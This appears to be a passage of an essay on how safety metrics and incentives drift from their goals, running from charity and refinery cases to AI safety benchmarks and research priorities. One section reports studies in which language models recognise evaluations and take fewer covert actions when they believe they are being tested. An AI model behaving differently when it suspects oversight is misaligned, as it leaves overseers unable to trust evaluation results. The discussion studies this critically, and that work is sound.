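Staff in the Asian office took the measure seriously and moved from "softer" projects to ones with countable results. They began repeating existing projects instead of developing new ones, and outside consultants who evaluated the office found that it was doing so to add a few thousand beneficiaries to the total. The office also avoided advocacy, meaning attempts to change policies or attitudes, because it is hard to say how many people advocacy helps and its effects usually appear after the planning period ends.

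The goal of its health work shifted from making people healthier to counting toilets. The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that local communities were healthier. The director of Asian operations told the researchers, "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure".

This is a single case, and a lack of evidence that health improved does not prove that it didn't, since the benefits of toilets may go unmeasured. The evidence on how the work changed is stronger, because the consultants and the staff described the same shift. TDO also closely fits the prediction about diverted resources. The staff's diligence made the damage possible, as they did not ignore the measure or fake the numbers.

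The researchers then spoke to the director in Britain who had introduced the measure, and his account was quite different. He said he had presented the figure only to give supporters a sense of the scale of the organisation's work. He knew it could not capture the value of what happened in the field, and it frustrated him that some people had come to see it as the most important thing. Meanwhile, several managers in Asia thought the measure was badly flawed and could hardly believe they had to take it seriously.

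Ramoglou and colleagues call this a failed "institutional game". People who promote a policy may not want others to carry it out, although theorists had generally assumed that they do. A director who tells staff to perform well on a measure may believe in it, not care what they do, doubt it but insist on it anyway, or doubt it and quietly expect only token compliance. Because the words are the same in every case, staff have to guess which is meant. Colleagues who have worked together for years often can, but staff in an office on another continent may not be able to. The director cannot easily tell them, because admitting that an official measure is for show would make him look unprofessional or dishonest.

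His explanation deserves some suspicion, because he gave it after the trouble had started, and a manager whose measure has done damage has reason to deny that he meant it to guide anyone's work. Ramoglou and colleagues think that merely symbolic pressure of this kind is common, but one charity and some similar remarks about university rankings are not enough to show how common. They recommend telling staff openly what a measure is for and why it should not direct their work, and keeping it out of their performance appraisals. That would have helped the Asian office, but donors would still have received a number that the organisation itself did not believe in.

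The case makes it harder to treat disobedience as a sign of drift. If the Asian office had reported its numbers and otherwise carried on as before, an auditor would have found a gap between policy and practice, but the villages would probably have been better served. Ramoglou and colleagues defend such gaps only in measurement and auditing, and exclude ethical commitments such as respect for human rights. An AI safety programme has both a commitment to prevent serious harm and a set of scores used to demonstrate progress. A team that ignores a poor score to test something more dangerous may be serving the commitment. But a team that wants to avoid the work could offer the same excuse, so it is reasonable to ask what the team did instead.

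### Whether the gap can be shown

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, replied to Wijen that a policy nobody follows and a policy that doesn't work are different problems. A company that ignores its own policy risks its legitimacy, and outsiders can punish it when they find out, whereas a company whose policy is ineffective has a technical problem and needs a better design. This is partly a dispute about the word "decoupling", but the distinction has practical value because exposing and shaming a company will not improve a test that measures the wrong thing.

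They also objected that Wijen treats the goal as fixed, whereas they see goals as "moving targets". People often discover what they want only after seeing what they can do, and the firms, campaigners and governments involved in a standard may want different things from the start.

A vague goal makes it hard to prove that a policy has missed its purpose. TDO failed if its goal was better health, but it is less clear that it failed if the goal was to reach as many people as possible. Anthropic's stated aim, that its products should not make people "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, leaves open how much more likely is significant. The company and its critics can therefore honestly disagree about whether it is meeting that aim. A company could also come to define its goal as whatever its tests measure. It would then meet the goal by passing the tests, even if the danger stayed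 the same. One partial safeguard is to write down in advance what would count as failure, without referring to the tests.

Their other objection is that Wijen's trade-off is too static. A company that publicly promises more than it delivers may find that critics hold it to its word, and it may then change its conduct to avoid embarrassment. A policy adopted for show can become real practice, as the budgeting system did at the agency Tilcsik studied. On this view, demanding full compliance from the start would be a mistake, because it might discourage promises that would later have done some good.

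Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, agreed that symbolic adoption sometimes becomes real and that people's views of a goal can move closer together, but denied that those views would fully converge. A producer who joined a standard to gain access to a market will still resist expensive pollution controls, however often the two sides meet. In an opaque field, critics also often cannot see that a company has fallen short of its promise, so they cannot hold the company to it.

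### Severe AI risk as an opaque field

Wijen did not write about AI. What follows applies his scheme to AI companies to suggest where a well-run safety programme might still miss its purpose. It is not a finding about those companies.

Catastrophes have many interacting causes, so a stricter filter at one company could leave people less safe even if it blocked every request its designers wanted to block. It might slow down scientists working on vaccines, while a would-be attacker went to a competitor with a weaker filter. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the filters may well do much more good than harm, but the number of blocked requests would be the same either way.

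Practices vary too. Some companies run their models on their own servers, where they can screen conversations. Others publish the weights, and a rule that requires filters does little there, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. A company may also use a model internally long before it sells access to customers, so a rule that requires tests before public release comes too late for that use. The companies that followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks were in the same position as Wijen's producer, who looks at what the neighbours do.

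Much of the relevant behaviour is also hard to observe. Attackers hide what they do, and outsiders can see little of what happens inside a company. Wijen was thinking mainly of firms that conceal their conduct to save money. Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters suggest that a company can also fail to notice its own lapses, since Anthropic had overlooked the gap itself.

If the rest of the argument carries over, attempts to deal with this through fixed thresholds, test schedules and standard safeguards will improve compliance but make the goal somewhat harder to achieve. The size of Wijen's trade-off probably varies from case to case. It hardly arises in checking whether all of a company's traffic passes through a filter, because engineers can verify that directly, and a strict rule with frequent inspection seems right for it.

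Following a policy while missing its purpose is more of a problem when a company judges what a model could help a person do. A list of tests that made sense when the company wrote it may miss the abilities that matter two years later, so staff who notice this need the freedom to test something else. But that freedom also lets a company in a hurry pick a test that its model is likely to pass.

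## How measured tasks draw effort away from unmeasured ones

A safety researcher at an AI company might spend a week making a model's filters harder to get past, which raises a score. A week spent looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet will usually produce nothing to report. If the company rewards the score, it also draws effort away from work that no score covers, and economists have worked out when such a reward does more harm than good.

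### When the best reward is none

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers tie pay to results far less often than standard theory implied they should. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so pay affects how people divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work. Their example was an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. In 1989 one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests.

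In the main version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the strain on the worker depends only on the total effort. The worker enjoys working up to a point, and so will do a certain amount for a fixed wage. On that wage, the worker doesn't care how the effort is divided and is willing to divide it as the employer prefers.

Suppose the employer now adds a small bonus for the task it can measure. An hour on either task takes the worker the same effort, but the measured one now pays more, so the worker spends every hour on it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to offer no bonus, even if it can measure the other task perfectly and the worker does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why homeowners' contracts with builders seldom include a reward for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive.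 A builder in a hurry may skimp on detail and advice, which the homeowner cannot easily measure. Such rewards are common in commercial contracts, where buyers can specify and check quality.

The assumption that only total effort matters is extreme. In a more general version, where the worker does some of both tasks and risk plays no part, the best reward for the measured task is:

best reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

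B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 15 and the fraction is 0.5, the best reward is 10 − (0.5 × 15), or 2.5. If the fraction is 0.8, the best reward is −2, and the employer would want to discourage the measured work even though it is useful.

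The fraction can also be negative, because some tasks make others easier. A researcher who attacks a filter to improve its score may come across a danger nobody had thought of. When measured work helps in this way, the company should reward the score more strongly. So it matters whether a company's measured safety work helps the unmeasured work or only competes with it for time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cited electronics firms, which tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent agents on commission elsewhere. They also cited fast-food franchises, whose owners kept at least 90% of sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. These patterns fit the theory but could have other causes, since franchise owners also put their own money at risk.

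One remedy the model implies is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone else, with weak ones. An AI company could set targets for the team that maintains its filters and none for the people looking for unfamiliar dangers. This protects the second group's attention, but leaves it without a number to show when managers ask what it has achieved.

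### How far a measure points from the goal

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) shows how to calculate what an employer loses by rewarding an imperfect measure. Let a be a list of the worker's effort on each task. The true value of the work is f·a, the sum of each effort multiplied by its importance. The measured performance is m·a, where m lists the weight the measure gives each task. Effort costs the worker |a|²/2, so each additional unit is harder than the last.

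If the employer pays a bonus b for each point of measured performance, the worker chooses effort a = b × m. The value minus the cost is then b(f·m) − b²|m|²/2, which is greatest when b = (f·m)/|m|². At that bonus, the employer and worker together obtain:

net value = (|f|²/2) × cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and m when both are drawn as arrows, and |f|²/2 is the most anyone could obtain with a perfect measure. A measure that points in the same direction as the goal yields this full amount, and one at a right angle to the goal yields nothing.

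Suppose a safety team has two tasks, and the second is three times as important as the first, so f = (1, 3). With a perfect measure, the net value is (1 + 9)/2, or 5. If the company measures only the first task, so m = (1, 0), then cos²θ is one-tenth and the net value falls to 0.5. The table also includes a crude measure that weights both tasks equally.

| Measure m | Best bonus | Effort on the two tasks | Value | Cost | Net value |
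|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The crude measure recovers most of the loss even though its weights are wrong. This supports measuring neglected work roughly instead of leaving it out, unless the rough measure is mostly noise. Baker's full model also includes noise, because a worker who dislikes risk has to be paid more to accept a bonus that depends partly on luck.

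The size of the bonus also matters. If a manager who overrates the narrow measure triples the bonus to 3, the worker puts 3 units of effort into the minor task. That effort produces a value of 3 but costs 4.5, which is worse than no work at all.

In Baker's example, the worker has no reason to begin the important task because it earns no bonus and nobody works without one. The rewarded task doesn't draw effort away from it, since working on one doesn't make the other harder. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, the worker was already doing the important task until the bonus drew effort elsewhere. An AI company could have either problem, but cutting the bonus would solve only Holmstrom and Milgrom's.

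Both models leave out professional conscience. Many people join safety teams because they care about preventing harm, and they would find it painful to ignore a serious danger for the sake of a score. This should weaken the measure's effect on how they spend their effort, though probably not remove it, since promotions and computing time may also depend on the score. The models also assume that the employer wants the true value f. An employer that mainly wants an early launch may be content with a measure that directs effort elsewhere.

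Experiments have not always found that workers neglect what isn't measured. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found that paying workers by the piece could raise both the quantity and the quality of their work. In their explanation, workers did not know how closely the employer could check quality, and took piece rates as a sign that it could check well. This effect may hold for simple jobs where an employer might plausibly inspect everything. It should be weaker for safety researchers, who often know better than their managers which parts of their work go unchecked.

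### Taking the measure for the goal

Unlike the people in these models, real managers sometimes treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, called this surrogation. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may start to think of the survey score as satisfaction itself. Choi and colleagues attributed this to a mental shortcut in which people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing.

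In two experiments, participants made managers' decisions, and researchers varied whether their pay depended on one measure of a company's strategy or on several. Participants paid on a single measure were more likely to act as though it were the strategy. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when pursuing the measure cost participants money, so a wish for higher pay cannot be the whole explanation.

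*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) extended this work with 80 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each played the general manager of a city water plant that wanted to cut costs, and chose among nine ways of treating the water. All nine kept microorganisms within the acceptable range, but the options that saved more money produced lower-quality water, which the case warned could harm the very old, the very young and the sick. Half the participants received a fixed payment worth $5, and the others received a bonus equal to 20% of the plant's savings. The average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, with higher numbers indicating more surrogation.

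Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and focused on savings, and the other half that it was flexible and would listen to warnings, but this made no significant difference. A few sentences about an imaginary council are a weak substitute for years in a real organisation, so little can be concluded about whether a company's culture matters. A bigger problem with the pay result is that participants with the bonus earned more by choosing larger savings, so they may have understood that savings were not the plant's purpose and taken the money anyway. The experiment is good evidence that pay changes decisions even when safety is at stake, but weak evidence that it changes what people believe the goal is.

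Surrogation may not require incentives. Bill Tayler, one of the researchers who named the effect, told Voyles (2023), in *Making your numbers*, that later experiments found people focusing on a number just because they knew somebody was collecting it. Tayler still described himself as "a big believer in the use of metrics" and saw surrogation as a predictable problem that managers should plan for.

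People also give more weight to numbers than to words when they compare options. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang et al., 2024) reports 21 experiments in which over 23,000 participants made choices about hiring, donations and policy. Each choice involved a trade-off, and people tended to favour the option that was better on the quality described in numbers. They found numbers easier to compare. The effect was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, so it may be stronger in companies run by engineers. At a launch meeting, a 98% pass rate may well outweigh a colleague's written concern about an untested risk, even if nobody's bonus depends on the pass rate.

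In experiments, paying people on several measures reduced surrogation. Later work by Choi and colleagues found that letting managers choose the strategy also reduced it, but merely discussing the strategy did not. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that a more flexible measurement system reduced surrogation in decisions about new products, but only when the business environment was changing quickly and the decisions carried opportunity costs. AI safety also changes quickly, but none of these experiments studied safety researchers or lasted long enough to show how surrogation develops over years.

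Surrogation is hard to detect by asking people whether they are gaming a measure, because they can sincerely answer no. A more revealing question would be what evidence would persuade them that the score had risen but the danger had not fallen.

### Low injury rates before an explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into an old drum that vented straight into the air, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, and injured about 180.

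The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2007 that the refinery's rate of recordable injuries in 2004 was the lowest in the site's history and about a third of the average for oil refining. Three major accidents at the site killed three workers in 2004. The rate could fall despite these deaths because it counts a death the same as a minor recordable injury, and most recordable injuries come from common mishaps such as slips and cuts.

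Explosions and everyday workplace injuries have different causes. Specialists therefore distinguish personal safety, which means protecting individual workers from ordinary accidents, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. A company can improve personal safety with boots, handrails and reminders while its pipes corrode. In roughly the decade before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a drum there had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid level in a tower had often risen too high during startup. BP had not properly investigated these warnings, and none of them counted as an injury.

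The refinery's bonus plan created the same incentive. The Board found that the 2003–2004 plan based half of the bonus on cost measures and only a tenth on safety, which it measured solely by the injury rate. In Baker's terms, the plan gave process safety a weight of zero while rewarding managers for cutting costs, including spending on process safety.

BP also commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The Baker Panel concluded in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, and that relying on those rates had made it harder for the company to see the risk. The panel said other companies had made the same mistake. The industry later created separate process-safety indicators.

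Budget cuts, worn equipment, tired operators and poor supervision also contributed to the explosion, and managers might have neglected the unit even without a reassuring injury rate. Investigators studied this plant because it had exploded, and many plants with equally low injury rates never do. The case therefore shows that a low rate can coexist with a growing hazard and make people less curious about it, but not that a low rate predicts disaster.

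Five years later, on 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that made a worker miss work. In 2011 Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, measured by the rate and potential severity of recordable incidents, and cited this to explain executives' bonuses. After public criticism, senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

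### Meta's count of rule-breaking content

A technology company can have a similar problem when it measures harm to its users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a figure it calls prevalence, the share of content views that went to content breaking its rules. It estimated that bullying and harassment accounted for 0.05% to 0.06% of content views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021.

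In the same year, Meta's own researchers asked Instagram users about their experiences in the previous seven days, and 28.3% said they had witnessed bullying. A group of American states compared the two figures in a 2023 lawsuit against Meta, arguing that the published one misled the public. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant and worked on the survey, testified about it to the US Senate that November. About one in eight respondents under 16 had reported unwanted sexual advances within the seven days.

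The bullying figures may be consistent. If 0.055% of views are of bullying and a person sees 600 items in a week, the chance of seeing at least one instance is 1 − (1 − 0.00055)⁶⁰⁰, or about 28%. This assumes that bullying is spread evenly, which it surely is not, and 600 is only an illustrative number. But a tiny share of views can still reach many people, so whether a problem looks solved can depend on whether it is measured per view or per person.

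Prevalence includes only content that breaks the rules, and Béjar's main complaint was that much of what upset people broke no rules. A stranger's repeated messages might make a 14-year-old girl want to leave Instagram even if no single message violated a policy. A team judged on prevalence has no reason to work on those messages, and it could lower its figure by narrowing the rules.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things and that Meta acts on both. The first claim is true and the second is plausible. Surveys also have weaknesses, since people forget, disagree about what counts as bullying, and may report an argument between strangers that harmed nobody. But Meta regularly published its prevalence figure, which made the problem look small, while most outsiders learned of the survey from Béjar and the lawsuits.

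### What AI safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Safety benchmarks are convenient for companies and outsiders because they turn a vague goal into a number that can rise from one model to the next.

In 2024, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues asked in *Safetywashing* whether progress on such tests was progress in safety. They ran dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to combine the results into one capability score, weighted to best capture how the models differed. They then calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with that score, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically and 0 would mean no relationship.

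Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with models' general capability. The correlation was about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A company could therefore improve on either test by building a more capable model, without any safety research. The correlation was only about 0.2 for one measure of whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. It was strongly negative for a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, on which more capable models looked more dangerous.

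A benchmark with a high correlation can still measure something relevant to safety. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in one respect, whatever the reason. The problem arises when a company presents the improvement as evidence of its safety team's work, or when researchers spend their time on something that would have improved anyway. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, because a benchmark that scored models at random would have no correlation. The figures come from models far weaker than those of 2026, but the method remains useful for checking a new test.

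Benchmarks also often define poorly what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and many set out to measure concepts with disputed definitions, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Two companies can therefore both report excellent scores for harmlessness and mean different things by it.

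*The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, an undated talk abstract, objects more specifically to questionnaire-style tests. Its title refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Researchers often describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. When the same model works as an agent, it receives different information, can take different actions and deals with an environment that responds. Its answers to the questionnaire are evidence about its behaviour only if it can predict that behaviour and tends to report it accurately. Giving an agent real tools and watching it for days takes more time and money than asking it questions, which also produces a simple score, so the incentives Holmstrom and Milgrom describe favour the questionnaire.

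Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on studies of industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC* to argue that even a good benchmark tests a component, while safety is a property of the whole system of models, software, users and managers. Accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. In their example, an American healthcare system used a model to choose patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained the model to predict healthcare costs, which were easier to measure. Because less money was spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but missed it in the proxy they chose.

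Kroll and colleagues also reject the usual debate about existential risk from AI, which they see as a distraction from how harm arises in particular systems. Their point about components doesn't depend on that view. Most of the harms in a frontier safety framework depend on who is using a model, what tools it has and whether anyone would notice, and a score for the model alone leaves these out. A component test can still reveal some problems without an analysis of the whole system, for example if a model readily explains how to make a nerve agent.

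### Tests that models recognise

Testing an AI model can change the behaviour being measured, whereas injury rates don't change just because workers suspect someone is counting, unless some injuries are concealed. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

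Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user. In one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being evaluated and more if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, but a company that looked only at the falling rate would have credited all of it to the training.

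In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The institute had tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

This reduces how much a good result can prove, though it does not show that the model would have behaved worse if it had suspected nothing. After 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate in such situations is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, and suspicion might change its behaviour, only about 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Forty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of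 up to about 7%, and that limit would be higher if the model sometimes suspects a test without mentioning it.

A company could respond by making its tests more like real use, which is difficult and expensive. It could also try to lower the 96% figure by training the model to mention its suspicions less often. The figure would improve, but the researchers would lose their best clue about which test results to distrust.

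## Why safety teams choose familiar and tractable problems

Even if an AI company stopped rewarding scores, several ordinary habits would still lead its safety researchers to choose problems they already know how to handle.

### Skills, reviewers and funders

Companies hire people for skills they have already shown, and new staff look for problems that fit those skills. Hiring through friends and colleagues narrows the range further. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take somebody he knew than to check a stranger. People who know one another have often trained in the same places, and shared training is also how professional norms make organisations alike.

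A popular research topic can attract more people to work on it. Customers mostly don't see mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through the parts inside it. But *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that impressive results in the field help a company hire technical staff, who presumably then want to do more of this work.

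Researchers also build careers on published work, so they consider what their employer will let them publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this shaped "what projects people are even willing to take on". This is one anonymous account, but the effect it describes could occur even if the company blocked few papers, because researchers might avoid projects they expected to cause trouble.

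Outside the companies, much safety research depends on a small circle of donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in a neighbouring field, pointed to practical incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

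Speed also affects which problems teams choose. An experiment on a language model can give a result within days, while an attempt to work out what "deception" means for a machine may give nothing for years. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years can reasonably prefer the experiment.

### Wentworth's case against easy problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that these pressures had already led most of the field to choose problems for being easy and to neglect the ones that humanity's survival could depend on. He compared this to a man looking for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

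His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when it has learned to output something else. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a human judges. He soon has some small results to show, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily tell whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

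An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people start on easy problems, where each has an 80% chance per year of producing something, and 100 start on hard problems, where the chance is 20%. Anyone who produces nothing in a given year leaves. After three years, about 51 people remain on the easy problems (100 × 0.8³) and about one on the hard ones (100 × 0.2³), even if no researcher, manager or donor prefers easy work.

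Wentworth's second mechanism is psychological. Carol, who also studies latent knowledge, notices that a model could tamper with its sensors and make a problem undetectable, leaving her no feedback to learn from. She wonders for a few seconds how to do without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that the easier version is a useful first step or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

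Selection can also operate on opinions. Wentworth describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. He consults two clever advisers, one of whom thinks safety is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other's view can be reconciled with racing if it is stretched a little, so the company adopts it as its official position. The executive may be entirely sincere. The choice affects drift because it determines which problems the company's safety team regards as its job.

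None of this shows that the easy problems are the wrong ones, and Wentworth concedes that his selection model would work the same way if they were the right ones. He assumes that most current work misses the point and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One later reviewer on the forum where he posted the essay thought much of what he criticised was "correct prioritization by tractability", but agreed that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. Another found his account of flinching insightful but thought that people could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at one big problem.

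The case for choosing tractable problems rests partly on arithmetic. If one problem is ten times as important as another but a year's work is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, the less important problem is the better use of the year. This reasoning works when each solution does some good by itself, but less well when safety depends on solving every problem. Suppose a good outcome requires success on two independent problems, with chances of 80% and 10%, for an overall chance of 8%. Raising the first to 90% brings the total to only 9%, while raising the second to 20% doubles it to 16%. Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and his critics is about which of these situations is closer to the real one, and how much anyone's work could raise the lower chance.

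People also disagree about what the hard problem is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, while things look "rather grim for everyone" to someone who thinks the problems are much harder than that. So two informed people can look at the same team's work and disagree about whether the team has drifted.

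Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a mostly separate community. One reviewer replied that he was wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training programme. Members of a separate community would also have familiar problems to work on and friends to hire.

### When solving a visible problem speeds up release

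Wentworth complains that work on easy problems achieves too little. In November 2025 Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argued that some of this work could do harm even when it succeeds.

Dai divides safety problems by whether the company leaders and governments who decide on a release can see and understand them. These decision-makers are unlikely to allow the release of a system with an obvious unsolved problem, but a problem they can't see or don't understand won't delay it. Solving the visible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to deal with the hidden one. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have little or even negative value, and that the best use of a researcher's time is often to make a hidden problem visible, which can be almost as good as solving it.

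Frontier safety frameworks give this argument some support because they list the problems that can delay a model's release. A company that promises strong classifiers before it releases a model with dangerous biological knowledge can release the model once the classifiers work. A danger that the framework omits causes no such delay, however serious it is.

The argument assumes that leaders wait for obvious faults to be fixed before releasing a model, and critics doubted that they do. In July 2025 xAI's Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. If companies release models with obvious faults anyway, fixing those faults loses little time and spares people some harm. Leaders may also ignore hidden problems that researchers expose.

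Another reply is that researchers have to learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. By Dai's account, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the technique of training models on human preferences, has defended work on visible problems on roughly these grounds. Dai asked in response whether some less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. A more general objection is that people could excuse almost any neglect by arguing that others will respond badly to something plainly useful, and that such arguments have a poor reputation.

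Dai's reasoning is more useful to a safety team as a question than as a rule. Before starting on a problem, the team can ask what the company will do once it is solved. If the company will release a more capable model three months earlier, the team should know what else it would have wanted to check in that time.

### What the companies publish

If these critics are right, company research should be concentrated in a few areas. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, searched for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to the category that fitted it best.

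| Research area | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training models on people's judgements | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explaining a model from its inner parts | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Studying whether models try to gain control | 3 | 4% |
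| Honest AI | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Building AI on different, safer principles | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Building misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limiting the damage a disloyal model can do | 0 | 0% |

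Four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, human feedback, also makes chatbots much more pleasant and useful, so a company would pay for it even if it had no concern for safety. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour well-understood methods in this area over speculative ones such as debate, because the benefits come sooner. By that account, the work of Wentworth's Bob was already some way from the most tractable problems.

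The commercial explanation fits interpretability less well. Interpretability promised little immediate profit but still came second, largely because of Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than its incentives. That makes interpretability an example of choosing familiar problems more than easy ones, because the work was hard but the researchers already knew how to do it.

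Companies may have worked on subjects that show a zero in the table. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had built a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the search excluded its papers because of their titles or the first author's employer. Companies also have good reasons to keep some work private, particularly on robustness, where attackers could learn from a paper how to get past a defence. Counting papers also gives a paper on a small idea the same weight as one from a two-year project.

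Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They made a partial exception for Anthropic's work on model organisms. The exception was justified, because by 2026 Anthropic was using deliberately misaligned models to test its auditing tools.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It used keywords and then a language model to class 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies' work increasingly focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, and much less on what happens when people use them.

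They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the corporate papers matched, compared with 6% of the academic ones. These percentages are of all the generative AI papers, including the many unrelated to safety, so they don't mean that 96% of safety work ignored these risks. The small gap between corporate and academic papers suggests that company incentives are only part of the explanation. Academics also cannot easily study how people use AI in practice, because the companies hold the data.

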